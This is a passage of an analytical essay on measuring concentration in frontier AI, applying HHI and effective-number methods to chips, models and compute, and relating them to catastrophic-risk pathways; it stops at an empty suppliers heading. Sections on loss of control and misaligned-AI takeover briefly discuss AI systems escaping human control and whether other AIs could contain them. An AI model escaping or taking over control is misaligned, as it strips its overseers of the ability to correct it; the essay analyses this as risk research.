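# How to Measure Concentration in Frontier AI When the Concern Is Catastrophic Risk

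## What a concentration figure measures

Concentration is the degree to which a few holders account for most of some quantity, such as sales, land or computing power. In discussions of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the developers who build them), people use the word to argue that too few actors control the technology, or that too many are gaining control of it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and lists market concentration and single points of failure among the systemic risks of such AI. The concern here is catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death, loss of human control over AI, or an irreversible seizure of power. The likelihood of such an outcome, and what anyone can do about it, depend partly on how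 many actors could cause it and how many would have to cooperate to prevent it.

That number depends heavily on what one counts. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the layers of the AI industry on a common scale. One company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. The market for chip-design software is about as concentrated as a market of five equal firms. Releases of frontier models are as dispersed as if twenty developers had equal shares, but when the same releases are grouped by country, they are as concentrated as if two or three countries had equal shares.

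### From chip maker to user

Compute is the capacity of AI chips to train and run models. Analysts often state it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same capacity. In training, a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it performs well. Running the model means using the finished parameters to respond to requests. Developers pay for training up front and for running the model with each request. They can also get better answers by using more compute on a single problem, which Bengio and colleagues call inference scaling, so extra chips remain useful to an actor whose model is already finished.

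A chain of companies connects chip manufacturing to the users of AI models. The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet scanners that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron together make all the high-bandwidth memory. Cloud companies buy the finished chips, install them in data centres and rent out the capacity. Developers, or labs, rent or own that capacity and train models on it. Users are the people and firms that give the models work, often through another company's product. Economists call the chip end of this chain upstream and the user end downstream. One company can occupy several stages. Google, for example, designs chips, owns data centres and develops models, so a count at almost any stage includes it.

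### Three choices behind every figure

Producing a concentration figure requires choosing a quantity to count (chips, model releases, users, revenue), a kind of holder to assign it to (a lab, a company, a state) and what to include in the total. An invented example shows how much each choice matters.

Suppose five labs own all of the world's one million H100-equivalents, with 400,000, 300,000, 150,000, 100,000 and 50,000 each. A lab's market share is its amount divided by the total, so the shares are 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent. The simplest summary is the combined share of the largest few labs, which here is 85 percent for the top three. It needs little data, but it doesn't show how the top three divide that share. If one lab held 75 percent and five others held 5 percent each, the top three would also have 85 percent.

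The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, deals with this by squaring each share before adding:

$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is the share of holder $i$ as a fraction of the total. With shares in percent, one can leave out the 10,000 and simply add the squares. The five labs give 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850, while the lopsided world gives 5,750. A single holder of everything scores 10,000, and a crowd of tiny holders scores close to zero. Few people have a feel for what 2,850 means, so economists divide 10,000 by the index to get an effective number: the number of equal-sized holders that would give the same index. Akimitsu credits this reading to Adelman (1969). For the five labs it comes to 3.5.

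Squaring the shares gives small labs less weight in the index than their share of chips, which matters for catastrophic risk. The largest lab owns 40 percent of the chips and contributes 56 percent of the index, while the smallest owns 5 percent and contributes less than 1 percent. If 50,000 H100-equivalents were enough to train a dangerous model, all five labs could train one, and 3.5 would be an undercount. Whether a small holder matters depends on what makes an actor decisive, which the index doesn't measure.

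Changing one choice at a time, from the same starting point, gives very different answers:

| What is counted | Shares (percent) | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, by lab | 40, 30, 15, 10, 5 | 2,850 | 3.5 |
| Chips, by country | 75, 25 | 6,250 | 1.6 |
| Chips, by lab, with another million in very small hands | 20, 15, 7.5, 5, 2.5, and many tiny shares | about 713 | 14 |
| Users, by lab | 20, 10, 5, 60, 5 | 4,150 | 2.4 |

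For the country row, the labs with 40, 30 and 5 percent are in one country and the other two are in another. Grouping labs this way raises the index just as a merger would. *Guideline 1* of the 2023 merger guidelines from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission notes that combining firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*. The same formula applies whenever we count two holders as one, whether or not they have a formal agreement. Counting the two biggest labs as one would by itself add 2,400 points.

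Widening the boundary lowers the index. Adding a second million chips, scattered among thousands of owners, halves every lab's share and so cuts the index to a quarter of its previous value. The labs still have as many chips as before and can train the same models. In the last row, the lab with a tenth of the chips has most of the users, so the leader changes along with the index. A reader could not tell from the two index values alone that the leader had changed.

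### The same choices in real data

Akimitsu's figures, mostly for 2025 or July 2026, show a similar spread. Each effective number below is 10,000 divided by the index. The two country rows come from squaring the Chinese and American shares Akimitsu reports.

| Quantity | Holder | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet scanners | Firm | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | Firm | 8,100 | 1.2 |
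| High-bandwidth memory | Firm | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip-design software | Firm | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud revenue | Firm | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Model usage on OpenRouter | Firm | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Model usage on OpenRouter | Country | about 5,450 | 1.8 |
| Frontier model releases, 2025 | Developer | about 490 | 20 |
| Frontier model releases, 2025 | Country | about 4,040 | 2.5 |

Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration is modest among the companies that get most of the public attention and severe among their suppliers. The country figures complicate this: usage is spread over a dozen firms, each with less than a fifth of the total, but Chinese models account for about 66 percent of it and American models for 33. Akimitsu also gives a country index of 5,539 for releases in 2026, but that figure covers only 23 models from the first seven months of the year, so the 2025 figure, based on 164 models,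 is more reliable.

The quantities in the downstream rows need careful interpretation before anyone uses them to assess danger. A count of releases gives every model equal weight, so a developer that published ten modest models would have ten times the share of one that published a single far stronger model. An effective number of twenty developers is therefore weak evidence that twenty developers are near the frontier. The usage rows describe traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many companies' models, and Akimitsu cautions that this traffic is not a census of model use. For cloud companies, the figures use revenue as what Akimitsu labels a proxy for installed computing capacity, so they do not directly measure who holds the compute.

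Sources also tend to lump small holders together as "other". Akimitsu includes this remainder in the total but does not square it, which in effect assumes that it consists of very many tiny holders. The index is therefore a lower bound. In the invented case, if a source named only the top three labs, this method would give 2,725. If a single lab held the unnamed 15 percent, the true figure would be 2,950. The possible error is small in that case because the leaders dominate, but it grows with the unnamed share.

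### How competition authorities draw a market

For decades, competition authorities have set market boundaries by asking what buyers could switch to. The Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, another part of the 2023 guidelines, describes a common method called the hypothetical monopolist test. The analyst takes a candidate group of products and imagines that one profit-maximising firm is their only seller, now and in future, while the terms of all other products stay fixed. The analyst then asks whether that firm would impose a small but significant and lasting price rise, often 5 percent, or an equivalent drop in quality. If it would, the group is broad enough to be a market. If the rise would be unprofitable because too many customers would leave, the group is too narrow, and the analyst adds the products they would switch to.

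The test could be applied to AI by supposing that one firm sells access to every frontier model and raises the price by 5 percent. Companies that use the models to sort e-mail might switch to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If enough of them switched, the market would have to include open-weight models, and the frontier sellers' shares would fall. Companies that need the best available model for hard programming work might stay and pay the higher price. The guidelines allow a separate, narrower market around such customers if sellers can set different terms for them and they cannot avoid those terms by buying through someone else. The broad market and the narrow one can therefore both be valid, and the Department of Justice accepts that "there can be many places to draw that line". The 2023 guidelines list the test as one tool among four, and Shapiro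 (2024), in *Evolution of the Merger Guidelines*, thinks this demotion may weaken enforcement against mergers between competitors.

Once the agencies have defined a market, they compute its HHI and call anything above 1,800 highly concentrated. They presume a merger illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. Five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667. The threshold is a convention, and the agencies have changed it twice since adopting 1,800 in 1982. They raised it in 2010; the Congressional Research Service (2024) gives the 2010 trigger as an index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200. They returned to 1,800 in 2023 because they judged that it better reflected the law and the risk to competition. A market of five equal firms therefore stopped being highly concentrated in 2010 and became so again in 2023, even if no firm changed size. Where shares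 are hard to measure, or a wide gap separates the main rivals from the rest, the Department of Justice allows a count of significant competitors instead.

### Market power and catastrophe

Even within economics, a concentration index is weak evidence of market power, meaning a firm's ability to hold prices above the competitive level. Shapiro's *Protecting Competition in the American Economy* (2019) favours stricter merger control, but by Akimitsu's account it also argues that concentration can rise because efficient firms are winning customers, so the cause has to be established market by market. Akimitsu also summarises Berry and colleagues (2019), who warn against returning to the discredited practice of inferring market power directly from concentration. Changing the market's boundary can even reverse the measured trend. Akimitsu cites Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues (2021), who found that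 concentration in US product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 while it fell locally.

Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, explain how that can happen. When regional retailers expand across the country, national concentration rises, though shoppers in each town may have more stores to choose from. They conclude that concentration figures cannot be informative about market power unless the products counted are reasonable substitutes. A reply in The Sling, an outlet for competition policy research, defends using broader industry data because academics, unlike enforcers, cannot subpoena a company's transaction records. That is a fair reason to use rough data, but it does not make the data informative about market power.

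The substitution test is the right one for prices, but it can put the market boundary in the wrong place when the concern is catastrophe. An open-weight model that sorts e-mail as well as a frontier model belongs in the same market, whether or not it could help someone build a biological weapon. A very capable model that a lab keeps for internal use adds nothing to a count of sales, though loss of control could begin in that lab. The test also assumes an unregulated seller who wants profit, while someone studying a seizure of power cares about actors with other aims and whether rules would restrain them. Shapiro and Yurukoglu set political power aside as a distinct issue that would need very different evidence.

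Price can be a poor guide to harm even for an ordinary industrial input. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts. Akimitsu points out that a rise in an input's price raises a product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would raise the chip's cost by a tenth of a percent. But a manufacturer that could get no gallium could not make the chip.

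People worried about catastrophe may also disagree with antitrust enforcers about coordination. The Department of Justice says it distrusts mergers in concentrated markets partly because the remaining competitors may find it easier to coordinate, which can mean higher prices for customers. But easier coordination is a benefit if the aim is to get every leading lab to hold off on a dangerous training run.

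## When an actor is decisive

A promise by the leading labs to hold off on a dangerous training run protects people only if every lab that could carry it out joins in. A lab that stays out may matter more than all the others, even if its market share is tiny. So anyone counting decisive actors must first define "decisive," which has at least three senses.

An actor may be able to cause the catastrophe alone, as a small group could if it had a model that would help it design and release a deadly pathogen. An actor may also be able to block prevention. If a treaty to pause training takes effect only once every state with large data centres signs, any of those states can stop it by refusing, even if it doesn't want to harm anyone. Or an actor may tip a group over a threshold. If firms are replacing their staff with AI and people can't reverse the change past some level, some firm's decision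 will push replacement past that level, even though no single firm removes humans from the economy by replacing its own staff.

These abilities don't always go together. The group with the pathogen can cause a disaster, but the police can prevent it without the group's consent by arresting its members. The power to tip a group depends on what everyone else has done, so the same firm may matter a great deal one year and not at all the next.

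### One distribution, several counts

Suppose five developers have 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 percent of some capacity, such as compute. The HHI is 2,750 and the effective number is 3.6. If the leader can use its advantage to take control of everything, only the leader matters. If the outcome depends on a majority of the capacity, the top two are enough, since together they have 65 percent. If any holder can cause a disaster, all five matter. The effective number is 3.6 in every case, which doesn't match the number of actors that matter in any of them.

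The leader can reach a majority with the second-largest developer, with the developer that has 20 percent, or with the two smallest. The three middle developers can also reach one without the leader. Therefore, no single developer can block a majority. If the threshold were two thirds, the leader could block it, because the other four have only 60 percent between them.

A developer's power to tip the group is measured by counting how often its joining turns a minority into a majority, across the 16 ways in which the other four can join or stay out. The leader does this in 11 of the 16, the developers with 25 and 20 percent in 5 each, the one with 10 percent in 3, and the smallest in 1. The second and third developers therefore have equal power, although the second is a quarter larger.

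### Weakest link, best shot and sum

The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out in 1983 three ways in which people's separate efforts can add up to protection that they all share. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, explains them through the defences of a city. If one wall has an uneven height and attackers cross at the lowest point, safety depends on the least effort that any builder made. This is the weakest-link rule. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the greatest effort, which is the best-shot rule. If the strength of a single wall depends on all the work that went into it, safety depends on the sum. With $x_i$ for the effort of builder $i$, the three rules are

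$$\min(x_1,\dots,x_n), \qquad \max(x_1,\dots,x_n), \qquad x_1+\dots+x_n.$$

Varian then works out what happens when each builder weighs only personal costs and benefits. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody builds higher than the builder with the least to gain relative to cost would choose, since extra height elsewhere is wasted. Under the sum and best-shot rules, the builder with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work and the rest free ride. If costs vary, adding builders makes the city safer under these two rules and less safe under the weakest-link rule, because a larger group tends to include someone with more to gain relative to cost and someone with less.

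These rules describe protection, and they reverse when applied to harm. If safety depends on the weakest defender, harm depends on the most successful attacker. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, model a contest in which defenders follow the weakest-link rule and attackers follow the best-shot rule. They find that when all the players on a side value winning equally, one attacker does all the attacking. Real cases may be less clear-cut. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats Hirshleifer's weakest link and best shot as extremes. In the milder versions between them, low contributions count for more than high ones, or the reverse, but the others still matter.

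### Four vulnerable worlds

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which roughly match these rules. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and motives vary so widely that a few actors would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The last column of the table applies the senses of "decisive" to the four types.

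| Type | Bostrom's example | Source of the danger | Who is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Any holder with an extreme motive |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful actors have reasons to use a devastating ability | Each actor with that ability |
| 2b | Worse global warming | A great many actors have reasons to do slight damage | Nobody alone, though some may tip the total |
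| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology carries a hidden risk | Whoever uses it first, unknowingly |

Type 0 gets its name from an imagined physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter. Counting actors helps little here, because even fully coordinated actors would go ahead, mistakenly believing that the benefits outweighed the harms. Bostrom contrasts this with a variant of the Manhattan Project in which scientists calculate a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion will ignite the atmosphere, but continue because they fear Germany will get the bomb first. The physical accident is similar, but this case belongs to Type 2a because rivalry drives the decision to take the risk, so the number of rivals matters again.

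The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving the world towards easy nukes and warns against relying too heavily on governance. He disputes how likely these worlds are, but the types remain useful for counting actors whether or not he is right, because each specifies who would have to do what for disaster to follow.

### Misuse by any holder

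Misuse fits Type 1, but whether one holder is enough depends on how much damage a single incident does. Bostrom imagines a five-person team that needs a year to build one small nuclear device. Most cities would probably survive in a world with such teams. If the same year of work instead produced a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. In an intermediate case, any average person can build a bomb that destroys a city. No individual could devastate civilisation that way, but Bostrom expects that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. Each of them would murder many people, but the total harm would still follow the sum rule.

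Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, apply the one-holder version to AI and biological weapons. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills and access to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to multiply that number many times over. Their argument also covers actors who mean well. If several research groups have a model with dangerous biological capabilities, the group least worried about the risk can publish it whatever the others think, so protection follows the weakest-link rule.

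The effect of numbers is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. If each of $n$ holders has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a disaster, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n.$$

The chance in one year is about 10 percent with 5 holders and 64 percent with 50. Five holders also reach 64 percent if they keep the technology for ten years. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people capable of causing one. That is a good approximation while the total chance is small, but with these 50 holders it would put the chance at 100 percent.

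Each new holder adds risk, even if it is identical to the existing ones, because it brings a separate chance of bad luck. This differs from Varian's model, in which adding identical builders does not weaken a weakest-link wall. Holders can also differ in how much risk they add, so counting them doesn't show where to intervene. Suppose four of the five have a yearly chance of 0.5 percent and the fifth has 8 percent. The average is still 2 percent and the total is still about 10 percent, but removing the careless holder cuts the total to about 2 percent, while removing a careful one leaves it above 9.

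The assumption that holders fail independently is the one most open to doubt. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, points out that developers who share code may build systems with the same flaw. If all 50 holders failed together or not at all, the yearly chance of a failure would stay at 2 percent, but any failure would involve all 50 at once. The 2 percent may also depend on the number of rivals, an effect researchers study with models of racing developers.

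Loss of control can follow the same rule, but the holders are the labs that can build superintelligent AI, whereas for misuse they include anyone who can get access to a dangerous model. Bostrom expects that a large enough pool of developers near the frontier will include at least one team willing to build such a system without adequate safeguards. He is unconvinced that other AI systems could contain one that had escaped human control, since nothing guarantees that they would stay under control themselves, especially if they were near copies of the one that failed. Some people hope that the other systems would succeed, which would make protection a best shot, where one good defender is enough.

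### Seizure of power by the leader

A permanent seizure of power might kill few people and leave the economy intact, so Bostrom's four types fit it poorly. The relevant concept is a decisive strategic advantage, from Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other assets large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). This resembles a best shot, because only the strongest actor is in a position to win. But the outcome depends on the gap between the leader and the second-best developer, who may be able to resist, whereas the second-best wall doesn't affect the protection that the highest one gives.

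Analysts disagree about how large a lead would be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, with AI speeding up AI research, because a few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this seems to assume some capability level that beats every lower level, including the one just below. Progress may be smoother, so AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

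Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add several reasons why a follower could stay close to the leader. Followers can train on the outputs of the leader's model, which makes catching up easier than pushing ahead. State hackers could steal the model. They rate AI companies' security at two or three on a scale where five means withstanding top-priority operations by well-resourced states. A state falling behind could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Such a state can stop the leader from winning with few chips and no frontier model of its own, so a table of AI shares could leave it out.

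An intelligence explosion might still put one actor ahead too quickly for anyone to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that this speed would also make humans more likely to lose control of the systems, in which case no human actor would have the advantage. This is a good reply to someone who hopes to win the race, but it is less reassuring to anyone worried about catastrophe, because it replaces a seizure of power with a loss of control.

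In the five-developer example, the leader counts as decisive only if it is far enough ahead to seize power alone. If the others are close behind, no developer can do so. A 40 percent share of compute does not show which case applies.

Whether a lead makes an actor decisive depends as much on who holds it as on how large it is. In *Superintelligence 7*, a session of the online reading group on *Superintelligence* that Katja Grace ran in 2014, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first few atomic bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing a great deal of territory and industry to Germany. Grace found the scenario plausible for the United States as a whole, but thought that a small group inside the project would have struggled to do the same. A measure that assigned the bomb to the laboratory that built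 it would therefore have counted as decisive an actor that probably could not have used it to rule.

A count of one is also not always bad. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a dictator or an institution through which many people govern together. Bostrom argues in the 2017 paper that one can oppose a small group capturing the future and still want a singleton, since it could solve the global coordination problems that make Type 1 worlds so dangerous.

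### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires no attack or malicious actor. It argues that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP and payments for labour about 60 percent. If AI does the work instead, people lose the wages that give them influence as consumers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies can spend their growing wealth on influencing policy, which removes further obstacles to replacing people. Eventually, humans can no longer direct the systems they depend on.

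This is close to Type 2b. Each firm that hands work to AI adds a little to the total, and the natural quantity to count is work done by AI, assigned to the firms and agencies that adopt it. A large share of that total gives a firm the power to stop the process only if nobody can replace that firm. If the developer with 40 percent stopped selling and the other four filled the gap, the total wouldn't change. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar among adopters, where those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement eventually lose out to those who don't.

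*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If the scenarios do need continued progress, anyone who could halt it would be decisive. That might be a small number of labs or chip suppliers further up the chain, even though the harm itself comes from millions of adopters.

### From the pathway to the unit

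These cases support a general argument that the risk pathway fixes the unit of concentration, meaning the quantity one counts together with the kind of holder one assigns it to. It goes as follows:

1. A count of actors is useful for thinking about a catastrophe only if it counts the actors who are decisive for it.
2. Whether an actor is decisive depends on how separate actors' conduct combines and on what capacity the harm requires.
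3. Risk pathways differ in both respects.
4. So the pathway determines which quantity to count and which holders to assign it to.

The first premise is nearly true by definition. A count of actors who cannot cause, prevent or tip a catastrophe may describe a market well, but it has no bearing on the catastrophe. The five-developer example supports the second premise, because the same shares gave one, two or five decisive actors under different rules.

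This argument depends mostly on the claim that pathways to catastrophe differ, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give some support. They list five catastrophic risks from AI: takeover by misaligned systems, misuse of aligned ones, preventive war, an accumulation of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. They argue that these risks rest on substantively different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Preventive war is the hardest to capture with any single measure of AI concentration, because the decisive actor is a state that attacks to keep a rival from getting the technology, and it needs weapons rather than AI to do so.

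Still, the pathways overlap. Fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage makes preventive war attractive, and one reckless lab could matter for both misuse and loss of control. The conclusion is also a little stronger than the premises allow. If the danger is a seizure of power, we should look at the leader's capability and its gap over the next actor, but the leader could be either a lab or the state that could commandeer it. So the pathway rules out most units, and the choice among the rest depends on who commands whom.

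### The case for counting compute alone

One could object that it seems simpler to count compute and leave out the pathways, since all these capacities depend on chips. Labs need chips to train models, attackers need them to run models, and firms need them to replace workers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that national competitiveness could come to depend on access to AI chips. Bostrom argued in 2017 that if every developer had the same algorithms, the remaining differences in performance would come mainly from unequal access to computation and data.

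The distribution of compute alone doesn't determine how many actors are decisive, because the threshold depends on the pathway to catastrophe. Suppose that misuse takes 1 percent of the world's compute and domination takes half. In the five-developer example, all five developers would be decisive for misuse, but none could dominate alone.

Other assets can substitute for compute. A thief who copies a finished model avoids the cost of training it. Bostrom thinks a single company or small group is more likely to make a critical algorithmic breakthrough than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power. In the 2014 reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how a sudden change in the importance of a resource could raise a company's share of the world's resources from 0.01 percent to 90 percent. He considered this unlikely, but a count taken just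 before such a change would miss the company.

The objection is much stronger when applied to prevention. If frontier training needs large clusters of chips, whoever controls the clusters can block several pathways at once, including the gradual one, while that need lasts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the need to end eventually, as better algorithms, better hardware and methods for spreading training across many sites make big data centres unnecessary for going beyond today's frontier.

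### The case for one simple measure

The other objection is that officials can't run a separate analysis for every imaginable catastrophe, and a rough number that everyone understands may be more useful than several refined ones. Merger regulators have used the HHI this way for decades.

But merger control mostly addresses one kind of harm, which more competitors usually reduce. With AI, the same change can make one catastrophe more likely and another less likely. Going from 5 equal holders to 50 lowers the HHI from 2,000 to 200 and, under the assumptions above, raises the yearly chance of disaster from 10 percent to 64 percent. Yet Bostrom argues that closer competition makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. An official therefore can't tell from a fall in the index alone whether the change is good.

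Estimating the risk from each pathway and adding the results would produce a single number, but it would save no work, because someone would still have to count the decisive actors for each pathway separately. A simple measure is more defensible within a single law, since a law often addresses one main danger. A rule against biological misuse could apply to every model above a set level of biological capability, however small its developer. A rule against the seizure of power could apply only to the leading developer, and only when its lead over the next exceeded a set number of months.

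## Who owns, uses and supplies compute

A law that set its threshold in chips would have to specify whose chips it meant, because often one company owns a data centre, another rents it, and several more made the parts. Google leads among owners, OpenAI probably leads among developers, and ASML and TSMC lead among suppliers.

### Owners

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. No public register of AI chips exists, so the group works from what sellers disclose, as its *Methodology* explains. It estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from revenue and average prices, and then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia designed most of them, and in early 2026 it said its five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its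 data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the customers, then checks the split against each company's capital spending. It raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales from about 11 to 13 percent, because the lower figure implied that Meta spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips in a year of heavy investment in AI. Epoch AI counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as theirs, and Huawei's chips as Chinese.

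According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, its ownership figures credit a company with the chips it controls, even if outside investors own part of them, and credit rented chips to the cloud company rather than the lab that rents them. The total includes all delivered chips, whether or not they have been switched on. To add up different chips, Epoch AI divides each type's rated peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, its in-house AI chips, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions that real performance can differ from the rating, and that most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

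Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25 percent of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). If the other four companies had split their combined 46 percent equally, the five would add about 1,150 points to the HHI, and an unequal split would add more. The effective number of owners is therefore at most 8.7.

Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute. The remaining share belongs to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, businesses, research laboratories, and national projects that governments support but companies mostly own. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it.

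### Users

OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use, so a table of owners gives them almost nothing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, instead estimates how much compute five developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and running their models:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
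|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired. The order is uncertain because the ranges are wide. DeepMind may have been well ahead of OpenAI, or behind Anthropic.

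Google owns much more compute than its AI lab, DeepMind, uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that 3.4 million of the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents Google owned were running, because new chips take time to install. Google has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Much of that half serves outside customers, including Anthropic, but some runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. The other half runs DeepMind's research and consumer products, along with systems such as advertising and search. Epoch AI attributes 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half to DeepMind, or 46 percent of the running chips overall.

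Meta has no cloud business, but it uses large models to choose the posts and advertisements that people see. The researchers assign its frontier lab roughly half of the about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running at Meta, plus some 90,000 that Meta may have rented elsewhere. Meta owned more compute than OpenAI used, but Meta's frontier lab probably had much less than OpenAI did.

The evidence is better for some developers than for others. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity, and the researchers convert this into a number of chips using the power each type draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million chips, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo from OpenAI, its competitor, which told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of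 OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the difference. The researchers admit that their estimate of the split inside Google involves significant guesswork.

The table also counts chips inconsistently when cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. It includes the chips used to run Anthropic's models this way, perhaps a tenth of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for them. It probably leaves out the equivalent chips at Microsoft, which OpenAI did not pay for. Including those might raise OpenAI's figure by as much as 25 percent, to about 2.2 million.

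### Five developers or the whole world

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The developers' shares of that total are 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10 percent, so the HHI is about 2,200 and the effective number of developers is 4.5. The HHI is fairly robust to uncertainty about who leads. It rises to about 2,450 if DeepMind is at the top of its range, which would make it the clear leader, and stays almost the same if DeepMind is at the bottom.

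The choice of boundary matters far more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running, and if they take two quarters, about 12 million. Measuring the five developers against a larger total shrinks all their shares in the same proportion, so

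$$\text{HHI}_{\text{world}} \geq c^2 \times \text{HHI}_{\text{five}},$$

where $c$ is their combined share of the total. The result is a minimum because it treats everyone else as a crowd of tiny users.

| What the total includes | Combined share of the five (percent) | HHI, at least | Effective number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five developers only | 100 | 2,220 | 4.5 |
| 12 million worldwide | 51 | 580 | 17 |
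| 16 million worldwide | 38 | 325 | 31 |
| 20 million worldwide | 31 | 210 | 48 |

The effective number ranges from 17 to 31 depending on how long chips take to install, which is uncertain by three months. The 20 million row is the least suitable for comparison with the developers' figures because it includes chips that were not yet in use. In May, Epoch AI concluded that the five probably used less than half of the world's compute. Using the September medians, that is true if the total is 16 or 20 million, but narrowly false if it is 12 million.

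If 16 million is right and nobody outside the five uses more than OpenAI, the index is at most about 970. It reaches that maximum when the other 9.9 million belong to as few users as possible, which means five users as large as OpenAI and one smaller one. Under these assumptions, the effective number of users is between 10 and 31, and use is less concentrated than ownership however the remainder is divided.

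The right boundary depends on where the danger could come from. Chips outside the five are used for recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and programs for biology and robotics. The total should include them if anyone with enough chips to run a harmful model could pose the danger. If the danger could come only from training the next frontier model, most of these chips should be left out, unless their users could gather enough of them to train one.

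### Suppliers

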